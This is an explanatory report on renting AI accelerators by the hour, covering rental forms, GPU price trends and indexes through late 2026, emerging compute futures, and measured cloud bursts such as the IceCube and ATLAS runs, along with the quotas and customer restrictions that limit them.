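# Renting compute for AI: hourly prices, short bursts of capacity, and whether customer checks could limit them

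## What does it mean to rent AI compute by the hour?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. The provider owns the machines and houses, powers and cools them in a data centre. The customer runs software on them remotely and pays for the time it rents them. Many organisations that train or run AI models get their computing power ("compute") this way because the chips are scarce and cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

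Renting also lets a customer choose how to spread a budget over time. Someone who buys chips gets a fixed number and keeps them for years, while a renter can take a few chips for a long time or many for a short time. At a flat hourly rate, renting one chip for a year costs the same as renting 365 chips for a day, because both come to 8,760 hours of chip time. A burst is a large amount of compute that a customer rents for a short time and then releases. The effects of being able to spend a fixed budget in a day instead of a year, and whether anyone can control this, depend largely on what an hour of rental contains and on the terms under which providers sell it.

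### What an hour buys

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games, and most of the GPUs in AI data centres come from the American company Nvidia. Its H100 and H200 chips belong to one generation, and its B200 and B300 belong to the next. Amazon and Google also design their own accelerators. Rental prices are given per GPU-hour, which is one accelerator rented for one hour. Renting eight chips for three hours therefore comes to 24 GPU-hours.

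A GPU-hour measures time, though, not work done. The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, or 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> in an hour. Real jobs fall well short of that because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that a job achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, a respectable figure for a large training run, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour.

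Chips differ in how much computation they can do in an hour, and rents tend to reflect this. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up AWS “Blackwell” GPU Systems Against Prior GPUs And Trainiums* compares rates at Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business). An H200 delivered 3.17 times the 16-bit speed of an A100, Nvidia's chip from the generation before, and cost 3.07 times as much, so the same amount of 16-bit computation cost nearly the same on either chip.

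What an hour of rented compute can achieve also depends on software. If a new training method reaches a given level of ability with half the arithmetic, 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP with that method achieve as much as 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> with the old one. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so it can grow while the chip and the hourly rate stay the same.

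### Why some jobs need their chips side by side

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over many thousands of small steps. To spread the work, engineers commonly give each chip or group of chips its own share of the training examples. Each chip or group calculates how the parameters should change based on its examples, and all of them must combine their results before any can start the next step.

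The chips pool their results over the network. For a model of 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, one set of results takes up 140 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would take almost two minutes to send that once, while the 3,200-gigabit connection on AWS's servers with eight H100s would take about a third of a second. If the arithmetic in a step takes only a few seconds, the slower connection leaves the chips idle nearly all the time, and the customer pays the full rate for the idle hours. With the usual training methods, a thousand chips each in a different building are therefore a poor substitute for the same number in one hall.

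Inference, which means running a model after it has been trained, demands less of the hardware. The same 70-billion-parameter model is too big for the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, but it fits easily on a single server with eight of them. Copies of the model answering different users don't need to communicate with each other, so an operator who wants a hundred times the output can run a hundred copies wherever servers are available.

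Exceptions include large models with a "mixture of experts" design, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a study of the rental market by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, these models run best on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet in which 72 chips share one very fast connection, while the older H100 can still be the best value for training. Even so, this kind of inference needs tight coupling among dozens of chips, while a large training run needs it among thousands.

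### The forms of rental

The simplest arrangement is on-demand rental. AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* describes how this works on EC2, the service through which AWS rents out servers, which it calls instances. Customers pay by the second for the instances they launch, at a fixed hourly price. They alone decide when an instance stops, and they make no commitment, so the provider bears the risk of idle chips. Customers have no assurance that an instance will be available. According to AWS's *Spot Instances*, a request made when capacity has run out returns an "insufficient capacity" error.

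On-demand rental is the purest form of elastic capacity, which customers can add and give back at will while paying only for the time they use. This elasticity has always been partly an illusion. AWS head Matt Garman told journalists that the company wants "that illusion of infinite capacity" and conceded that the growth of AI had made it harder to sustain, as reported in The Nation's *AWS Chief Garman Projects Job Market Transformation* (2025). SemiAnalysis found that providers seldom change their posted on-demand prices, so when demand rises, fewer machines are available at first and prices rise only later.

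Cloud providers sell spare capacity as interruptible rental, which AWS and most of the industry call "spot". It can be up to 90 per cent cheaper than the on-demand price, according to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*, but AWS may take the machine back with two minutes' warning. AWS sets the spot price and adjusts it gradually according to long-run supply and demand. A customer can leave a standing request, which AWS fills again when capacity returns.

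The damage from an interruption depends on the job. If a server running independent inference tasks is interrupted, only the tasks in progress on that server are lost. In a conventional training run, losing one server can halt all the others until the job restarts from its last saved copy. A team that trains on spot machines therefore has to save often and accept some lost work, or build software that can keep training with fewer machines.

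Reserved rental runs for longer, usually a year or more. At AWS, a lower price does not necessarily include a guaranteed machine. With a Savings Plan, the customer commits to spending a set number of dollars per hour for one or three years and gets a lower rate, but AWS does not hold a particular machine for the customer. To guarantee a machine, the customer has to buy a Capacity Reservation, or a Reserved Instance for a specific location.

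Elsewhere in the market, the provider and customer usually negotiate a private contract. SemiAnalysis found that most GPU rental is under contracts of six months or longer. The large neoclouds, cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators, want at least a year and prefer two or three, and AI laboratories sign for four or five. Long contracts suit the neoclouds because they can be used to secure loans that run as long as the customer's payments.

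Under such a contract, the customer bears the risk that its needs will shrink or that a better chip will appear. In an interview reported in Stevens (2026), *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*, Aran Khanna, whose company Archera insures cloud commitments, asked how anyone can sign for three years when chips improve every year. He also said that access to a B300 takes a two-year commitment with 25 to 30 per cent paid up front. Khanna sells protection against these terms, and his claim cannot hold for the whole market, because AWS lists B300s for rent by the day. It is more plausible as a description of what neoclouds ask. SemiAnalysis likewise reported that smaller AI laboratories were agreeing to prepay more than 20 per cent on contracts of over four years, which had previously been unusual.

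The remaining form is rental by the day, where the customer books a short block of time in advance and pays for it upfront. AWS calls its version Capacity Blocks. The customer specifies the type of machine, how many, for how long and between which dates, and AWS offers a block that fits, at a price based on current supply and demand. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a block lasts from one to 14 days, or a multiple of seven days up to 182. Half an hour before it ends, AWS starts shutting down whatever is still running, to clear the machines for the next customer.

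According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a block can start between 30 minutes and eight weeks after the customer searches for one, and the customer cannot cancel it. A block can contain up to 64 instances, though not for every machine type in every region. An organisation can hold at most 256 instances in blocks on any date, across all its accounts. With eight Nvidia GPUs per instance, those limits are 512 GPUs per block and 2,048 per organisation. AWS places a block's machines close together on a fast network, which makes them suitable for training. Blocks do not count towards an account's limits on on-demand machines.

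AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives the example of a customer who books four instances, with 32 H100s in total, for 48 hours in March 2025. AWS charges $6,041 at booking for 192 instance-hours at $31.464 each, or $3.93 per GPU-hour (rates have risen since). The customer finishes an hour early and shuts everything down, which saves about $7 in operating-system fees but nothing on the chips. The customer gets a guaranteed price and date in exchange for taking on the risk of paying for unused hours. This is convenient for a short burst of work because the customer knows the full cost beforehand and owes nothing for the chips after the block ends.

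### Who sells it

The hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Accelerators are one of their hundreds of products, and their customers range from students to governments. The smallest number of chips a customer can rent depends on the type of chip. Through Capacity Blocks, AWS rents H100s singly or in eights. It rents B200s and B300s in ordinary servers only in eights, and its GB200 systems, which have faster links between the chips, in units of 36 or 72.

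Some neoclouds will rent a single GPU to anyone with a payment card, while others deal mainly in whole data halls. SemiAnalysis noted that Runpod and Lambda have built businesses on flexible short rentals. By early 2026, some of the biggest neoclouds had stopped selling single servers. At the top end, an AI laboratory might rent 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity in one contract, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. The laboratory often helps design the cluster and then runs its own software directly on the hardware.

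Marketplaces own few or no machines. Vast.ai, for instance, lists GPUs owned by others, from professional data centres to individuals with a spare server. The owners set the prices and the site takes a share. Most listings are for single chips or single servers. A buyer could rent dozens at once, but they would be in different places, linked by ordinary internet connections. This is good enough for many inference jobs and small experiments, but of little use for a large conventional training run.

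Some companies that rent compute resell it, including some very large ones. SemiAnalysis described it as common for a hyperscaler to sign the long contract with a neocloud and then resell the compute to an AI laboratory. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because lenders trust the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler keeps a share of the revenue. On a smaller scale, SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces during the shortage of early 2026. In both cases, the company that owns the chips has a contract with one customer while another runs jobs on them, which complicates any rule requiring providers to know who their customers are.

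## What does a GPU-hour cost, and what moves the price?

In the last week of November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and a B200 for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 rental prices fell by almost half between 2023 and late 2025, then rose again within months. One seller may also charge several times what another does for the same chip. Much of the difference between sellers comes from the form of rental, so a price means little unless the form is known.

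### Prices from 2023 to late 2026

The longest price series covers one-year contracts for the H100. SemiAnalysis publishes it alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, as a range that excludes the lowest 25 per cent and the highest 25 per cent of prices. In the first half of 2023 the range was $2.70 to $3.40 per GPU-hour. Its midpoint fell to $1.70 by October 2025, then rose almost 40 per cent to $2.35 by March 2026. These prices assume the customer pays a quarter of the contract upfront.

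On-demand rental cost $3.90 in the second quarter of 2024 and $2.20 to $3.00 at the end of 2025. From February 2026, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out and gave no price.

| H100, dollars per GPU-hour | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
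| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out | – |

The H200 and B200 came later, and many of the public price figures for them come from Ornn, a start-up that matches owners of spare GPUs with renters and publishes an index of completed deals. Ornn uses "spot price" as commodity traders do, to mean the price for delivery now, whereas cloud providers use "spot" for interruptible machines.

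The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour on Ornn's index in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. In March the H200 cost about $2.03, only 28 cents less than the B200. By mid-June the H200 was trading between $3.47 and $3.78, according to FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), a forecast of the H200's price. In late November it was at $6.53 on Ornn's index, more than three times the March price.

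Prices for interruptible machines are harder to find. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for interruptible B200s at AWS. The usual discount for interruptible machines had evidently disappeared during the shortage.

Providers' posted on-demand prices also rose. Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, raised its rates by 17 to 21 per cent on 1 October 2026 (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The table compares Nebius's rates with the August medians of posted prices compiled by the research firm AIMultiple (reproduced in Akash Network, 2026) and the late-November figures from EconoTimes.

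| Dollars per GPU-hour | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median posted on-demand price, August 2026 | 3.38 | 4.47 | 6.22 | 7.98 |
| Nebius on-demand, until 30 September 2026 | 3.85 | 4.50 | 7.15 | 7.85 |
| Nebius on-demand, from 1 October 2026 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| "Implied" price, 28 November 2026 | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 | 10.85 |

EconoTimes calls the November figures "implied" prices and does not name the index or the type of rental, so they are best read as a rough guide to market prices.

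The H100's price has changed much less over the past year than the other chips' prices. It rents for $2.95 an hour, about the same as its on-demand price in early 2025. The H200 costs more than twice as much, although the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. Its main advantage is memory, 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80, which matters most for running large models. A buyer who mainly needs arithmetic can therefore still rent an H100 fairly cheaply.

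### How an index is built, and why indexes disagree

A price index depends on whose prices it counts and how it weights them. For its one-year series, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against actual deals. It arranges some of those deals itself, which gives it good information but also a stake in the market.

For its composite index, SemiAnalysis collects prices every hour from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, reduces them to one price per provider and takes an average that gives hyperscalers more weight. It rejects implausible jumps, temporarily reuses a provider's last price if a new one is missing, and blends in the survey results gradually.

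From October 2025 to March 2026, the H100 composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while the same firm's one-year H100 price rose by 38 per cent. This is probably because the composite draws heavily on posted prices, which lag behind the contract market. A customer who watched only the composite would have missed the start of the shortage.

Posted prices also differ from what people pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals, while the median counts each listing whether or not anyone takes it. AIMultiple's medians also use advertised rates.

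Even the direction of prices can depend on the index. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis described a market with almost nothing left to rent. During the same period, Ornn's prices for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23 per cent below their January level, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). They recovered only in the spring. One-year contracts and immediate rentals are different products, but it is hard to see why owners would have cut prices for immediate rentals while buyers were competing for one-year contracts. Ornn's index may have covered too small a part of the market at the time.

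The same iXBT article and a report by Asianet Newsable disagree on how much H100 rents rose in 2026, though both cite Ornn figures from the same October post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm's crypto arm, a16z crypto, announced its stake in Ornn in *Investing in Ornn*. iXBT gave rises since January of 54 per cent for the H100, 111 per cent for the B200, 143 per cent for the H200 and 9 per cent for the A100. Asianet Newsable gave 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200.

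Asianet Newsable also reported a second measure from a16z: how far each chip's rent was above the level it would have reached by losing value evenly over six years. That gap ran from 9 to 143 per cent, exactly matching the lowest and highest "rises" in iXBT's report. iXBT most likely mistook the gap for the rise, so 35 per cent is the better figure for the H100. The arithmetic for that chip supports this, because nine months of even depreciation takes off 12.5 per cent, and a rent at 135 per cent of its January level is 54 per cent above the depreciated level. The H200 doesn't fit, because a 160 per cent rise would put its rent almost 200 per cent above the depreciated level, more than the 143 per cent maximum. a16z may have used different dates or starting points for the two measures.

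### Why the same chip costs more at a hyperscaler

Hyperscalers list the same GPU at three to six times the lowest neocloud price, according to *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which compared 52 providers for AIMultiple. The gap to a typical neocloud is smaller. Large customers also negotiate discounts from the posted price.

Part of the price difference pays for service. In Akamai's video *Tarifs des GPU*, Jon Alexander points out that two providers renting out the same B300 may differ greatly in the availability they guarantee and how quickly they replace failed parts. A customer whose provider has a poor replacement policy could be offline for weeks. Customers of the cheapest providers also have to do their own monitoring and management. Akamai sells managed cloud services, so it has an interest in this argument, but downtime and extra work do cost customers money.

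A hyperscaler sells storage, databases and security tools alongside its GPUs, and many customers already keep their data there. Moving a large dataset elsewhere to rent cheaper GPUs takes time and often involves a fee. An individual renting out a spare server on a marketplace can offer few of these additional services.

How much of this is worth paying for depends on the job. Cheap, unreliable machines may be good enough for independent inference tasks, but in a conventional training run, the saving on the hourly rate soon disappears if a thousand chips sit idle during a repair.

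### What drove the rise in 2026

SemiAnalysis attributed the rise mainly to demand for inference, pointing to image and video generators and to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. Its main example was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a quarter. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI tools return five to ten times their cost and concluded that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. That estimate relies on the firm's own experience as a heavy user, and other companies may get much less for their money.

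Supply was also short. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were about four and five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

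Electricity was another limit, because chips can't be rented out until they are in a building with power. In August the neocloud CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Customers made the shortage worse by holding on to the machines they rented. SemiAnalysis found that renters with on-demand machines would not give them up even after price increases, because they might not get them back. AI laboratories renewed their H100 contracts, some at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, which kept those chips off the market. Neoclouds that expected higher prices rushed to buy hardware, which tightened supply further.

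It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Tunguz noted that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in the B200's price, and took this as a sign that new models drive demand. But AI companies release major models so often that almost any jump would fall near one. Higher demand and scarcer supply would also both raise prices, so a price series alone can't separate them.

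### Why older chips rose too

Accountants usually assume that a chip loses value steadily as better ones appear. Many data-centre owners spread a chip's cost over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that this was too slow and, according to Tom's Hardware, accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation by $176 billion for 2026 to 2028. If he was right, rents for old chips should have been falling sharply.

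CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. The company has also said that it rebooked a batch of H100s at 95 per cent of the original price when their contract ended. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for H100s and H200s at up to twice the original price, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Both companies gain if investors believe chips last, and they chose which contracts to mention. But the indexes also show prices for older chips rising.

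The simplest explanation is that buyers who can't get new chips bid for old ones. Buildings also matter, because older data halls can't house Nvidia's newest chips without being rebuilt. These halls were designed for about 20 kilowatts per cabinet, which suits a server with eight A100s that draws 6.5 kilowatts and is air-cooled. A cabinet of the newest chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. An owner who doesn't rebuild therefore has to choose between renting out A100s and leaving the hall empty.

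Software has also helped, because companies now publish capable models that anyone can download and run ("open-weight" models), and these give old chips useful work. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that the cheapest open-weight model of a given ability completed a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. More efficient models can also raise total demand for chips by making new uses affordable.

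Older chips are still losing value relative to newer ones. On a16z's figures, the H100's rent rose 35 per cent in about nine months while the B200's rose 120 per cent, so the H100's rent fell by almost two-fifths relative to the B200's. The general shortage hid this by raising all rents. If the shortage ends, the H100's rent could fall quickly.

### The case for a fall

Rents have fallen before, with the one-year H100 price dropping by 44 per cent between the first half of 2023 and October 2025 as chips became easier to get. Providers can't easily stop such a fall, because an owner who has already paid for a chip still gains from any rent above the cost of running it. In August 2024 the newsletter Latent Space calculated that someone buying new H100s to rent out on demand could expect to lose money if the rent was below $1.65 an hour. Rents that low would discourage new purchases, but existing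 chips would stay on the market.

Prices showed some signs of weakness in late November 2026. SpaceX, which rents out part of its large stock of AI chips, cut its rate for smaller groups of Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200 and B300) from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic had reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5, well below Ornn's $6.53. These claims come from SemiAnalysis, and Elon Musk had said a week earlier that Anthropic would probably keep renting. Even if the claims are right, the new Blackwell rates are still above Nebius's posted prices.

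Rents also depend on what AI companies can earn from their customers. These companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and token prices fell in 2026 while rents rose. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), relaying the American outlet Axios, reported that the industry's margins were being squeezed and that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. If that goes on, AI companies will struggle to pay today's rents. But Kress drew the opposite conclusion from falling token prices, arguing that they had increased use and therefore demand for chips. The rise in rents so far is consistent with her view.

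Forecasters have a poor record on GPU prices. In June, FutureSearch expected newer chips to be the main force pulling down the H200's price by January 2027, but the price has since nearly doubled. By contrast, Bank of America projected that demand would exceed supply through 2029 (Tunguz, 2026, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*). The H200's price moved almost 15 per cent in the last week of November alone, so anyone budgeting for a burst a year ahead should allow for prices of half or twice today's level.

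### Can a buyer fix the price of a later burst?

Financial companies are building tools to manage this kind of uncertainty. These tools first require a reference price that both sides accept. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has long published oil and gas prices, began publishing daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in the United States. It lists on-demand and interruptible rental separately, which makes its figures easier to interpret than a blended index.

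With a reference price, traders can write futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for a later date. A start-up that expects to need chips could use them to protect itself against a price rise, and a neocloud could do the same against a fall. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced futures on the H100 and B200. Each contract is worth one month's rent of one chip, with prices taken from indexes by the data company Silicon Data. CME's rival Intercontinental Exchange plans cash-settled contracts on Ornn's index (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*).

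CME had aimed to start on 5 October 2026 but needed clearance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such contracts in the US. In August the CFTC instead asked for public comment and named opaque pricing as one obstacle to a mature market, according to Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). By late October it had received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). In November both exchanges were still waiting for approval, and Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reported doubts about whether GPU time is uniform enough to trade like metal or oil.

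Private deals are possible in the meantime. The trading firm FalconX arranged what it called the first over-the-counter swap (a contract between two parties without an exchange) on the future price of an H100-hour. People can also bet on GPU prices at Kalshi, a prediction market, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*.

Suppose a buyer plans to rent 1,000 H100s for 73 hours next spring, which is 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 100 one-month contracts. If the index rises from $3 to $4, cash-settled contracts pay the buyer $73,000. That covers the increase if the provider has also raised its price by $1, but if the provider has raised it by $2, the buyer is $73,000 short. The indexes disagree often enough to make such a gap a serious risk.

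The contracts also pay out in cash, which is little help if every provider is sold out. To fix the price and secure the chips, the buyer has to reserve machines. AWS's Capacity Blocks allow this up to eight weeks ahead, if machines are free on those dates. To reserve further ahead, the buyer would have to negotiate privately and may have to pay for a much longer rental than the job needs.

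## How many accelerators can be rented at short notice?

The largest burst with published measurements gathered 51,500 GPUs in just under two hours in November 2019. In early 2026, customers were struggling to find 64 GPUs. The difference in availability is smaller than it looks, because most of the 51,500 were old chips spread across three continents, which suited that job but would have been of little use for training a large model. The early 2026 shortage had also begun to ease by December.

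### Four measured bursts

*Running a Pre-Exascale, Geographically Distributed, Multi-Cloud Scientific Simulation* (Sfiligoi, Wuerthwein and colleagues, 2020) tested how many GPUs a customer could rent at once without a long-term commitment. The GPUs ran simulations for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, an array of 5,160 light sensors deep in the ice at the South Pole. The sensors detect flashes of light produced when a neutrino, a particle that rarely interacts with anything, hits something in or near the ice. To work out where a neutrino came from, physicists need to know how light travels through the ice, so they simulate the paths of vast numbers of photons.

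The team had planned to use only AWS and wanted 80,000 V100s, a powerful Nvidia chip of the time. According to the trade publication HPCwire, AWS, Microsoft and Google together could not supply that many. The team settled for whatever GPUs it could get, which meant eight types in 28 cloud regions (groups of data centres in one area). It chose a Saturday because other customers would be using less capacity.

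The pool reached 65 per cent of its final size in half an hour and 90 per cent in about 70 minutes. The whole exercise lasted a little over three hours and used about 97,000 GPU-hours. The team could not publish what it paid, but it had expected to spend $120,000 to $150,000. At its peak, the pool cost just under $20,000 an hour at the clouds' list prices for interruptible machines.

By today's standards, this burst provided little computing power for its number of chips. Only 9,200 of them were V100s, and the whole pool had a theoretical speed of 380 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at 32-bit precision. About 380 H100s reach the same speed at 16-bit precision, although 16-bit operations are simpler.

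Starting the machines went fairly smoothly, except in a few regions where the team hit internal limits and had to step in by hand. Stopping them was harder because, in some regions, bugs in the cloud's control software launched new machines when the team tried to shut old ones down. The team had to close thousands of machines by hand through a web page, and paid for them in the meantime.

The same team ran a second burst on an ordinary working day in February 2020. It rented only the best-value machine types and held about 15,000 GPUs for around eight hours, for roughly $60,000, according to insideHPC's *Second GPU Cloudburst Experiment Paves the Way for Large-scale Cloud Computing* (2020). IceCube completed 151,000 jobs, compared with 101,000 in the first burst.

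A later expansion was slower still. Sfiligoi, Wolter and colleagues (2021, *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds*) rented only Nvidia's T4, a small and cheap chip, and raised the number in steps from 400 to 2,000 over about two weeks. They paid about $58,000 for 16,000 GPU-days. Just as the pool reached 2,000, the cloud provider hosting the entry point for IceCube's jobs had a major network failure, and the system that assigned the jobs collapsed. The team quickly released all the machines to avoid paying for them while they sat idle. It resumed a couple of hours later with 1,000 GPUs, because only a fifth of the budget was left.

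The ATLAS Collaboration, which operates a particle detector at CERN, ran a similar test with ordinary processor cores instead of accelerators. *Total cost of ownership and evaluation of Google cloud resources* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) reports that in June 2023 the collaboration expanded its site on Google's cloud from the usual 5,000 or 10,000 single-core job slots to 100,000 in one to two hours. It then simulated 50 million particle collisions within 24 hours, a task that took eight to ten days on its usual computers. The collaboration ran the test twice, and each run used about $23,000 of computing at list price.

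ATLAS lost 11 to 13 per cent of its computing time in each run. In the first run, many machines accepted jobs before their software was ready. ATLAS added machines more slowly in the second run, but the loss was still in that range, partly because Google kept taking back a small number of the interruptible machines.

| Run | Peak size | Time to reach peak | Total length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
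| IceCube, November 2019 | 51,500 GPUs of eight types | just under 2 hours | just over 3 hours | $120,000–150,000 (expected) |
| IceCube, February 2020 | about 15,000 GPUs | – | about 8 hours | about $60,000 |
| IceCube, two-week expansion | 2,000 T4 GPUs | several days, in steps | just over 2 weeks | about $58,000 |
| ATLAS, June 2023 | 100,000 processor cores | 1–2 hours | under 24 hours | about $23,000 (list price) |

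### Why these jobs were easy to burst

An IceCube workload consists of thousands of independent simulation jobs, each needing less than five gigabytes of GPU memory, according to *The anachronism of whole-GPU accounting* (2022). Almost any GPU can therefore run one, wherever the others are running. Before the 2019 burst, the team copied the input files to storage in the different regions so that jobs could fetch them from nearby.

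The team also sized most jobs to take 15 to 30 minutes, so an interruption would waste at most half an hour of one chip's time. The cloud providers took back only about 2 per cent of the interruptible machines.

Even very old chips could contribute. The oldest type in the pool, the K520, took 310 minutes to process a test file that a V100 processed in 24. The team gave the slowest chips smaller files and accepted whatever they could finish. The two oldest types used about a quarter of the GPU-hours but produced less than 8 per cent of the results.

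Conventional training would have made much worse use of the same pool. Each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so a V100 given the same share of the work as a K520 would be idle more than 90% of the time. An engineer could use only the V100s, but the 9,200 of them were spread over many regions, an average of about 330 for each of the pool's 28 regions. Some regions probably had many more, but perhaps no more than a few thousand of the pool's 51,500 GPUs could have trained a model together in the usual way.

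Inference is closer to the IceCube case because copies of a model can run on scattered servers. However, fewer models fit on older or smaller chips.

### What stands between a customer and a burst

Cloud providers limit how many machines of each type an account can run, and new accounts have low limits. Modest increases can be quick. *The ISTI Rapid Response on Exploring Cloud Computing 2018* (2019) reports that AWS granted requests for more high-performance machines within 24 to 36 hours.

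The IceCube team needed far more, and support staff said they had no authority to approve such requests. The team had to find contacts at all three companies and convince senior managers that it could pay, would not overspend by accident and had a worthwhile purpose. Sfiligoi and colleagues wrote that this took more time than anything else in setting up the cloud machines. They suspected that providers set the limits to stop customers running up bills they can't pay, since a burst on this scale could cost a million dollars in a couple of days.

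ATLAS avoided this problem because it already had a contract. It paid Google a flat $56,631 a month, based on an expected average of 7,000 cores, with no cap on how many it could use at once. Google could raise the price at renewal if ATLAS used much more than that average. A newcomer would have to negotiate such terms first, and even opening an account can be slow for an institution. The IceCube researchers found this "surprisingly complicated" for accounting and legal reasons, and left it to a service that manages cloud accounts for publicly funded science.

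AWS exempts its prepaid Capacity Blocks from a customer's on-demand limits, perhaps because payment in advance removes the risk of an unpaid bill. The blocks have their own limit of 2,048 Nvidia GPUs per organisation. A single block of Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator, can contain up to 1,024 chips, according to AWS.

A customer needs at least four blocks to reach the ceiling of 2,048 GPUs, and those blocks may be in different data centres. The available locations depend on the chip. AWS offers blocks of eight-GPU H100 servers in 12 places and B300s in six, one of which is for US government work. It offers blocks of GB200 systems only in Dallas.

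For anything larger, the customer has to negotiate with a sales team, and the terms are more demanding. The neocloud IREN told investors in November 2026 that one customer's prepayment on a five-year contract covered about 90 per cent of the cost of the GPUs, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. This is far from elastic capacity, because the customer in effect paid for the chips before using them.

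A customer's nationality can also affect what it can rent. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, held talks about renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. Under one proposal, it would have paid 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia has also reportedly told its cloud partners verbally that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, but it has not confirmed this publicly. The instruction does not apply to existing leases, so it mainly affects companies seeking new ones.

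### Was anything free in 2026?

Quotas and contracts only matter if a provider has chips to rent, and in spring 2026 chips were scarce. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s across eight servers, and half the providers it asked were completely sold out. Most said no chips of that generation were coming off contract. By March it was becoming almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. Customers who wanted newly installed Blackwell chips had to wait until June or July.

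SemiAnalysis has a stake in the market, but it was describing its own failed searches, and on-demand machines were also sold out. A newcomer in March probably could not have rented a training cluster of even a few hundred H100s at short notice.

The market was still tight in mid-November. IREN said demand had not slowed and it had rented out H100s at double their original price. Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60 per cent since its introduction, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Both companies had reason to stress strong demand and were partly describing deals from earlier months.

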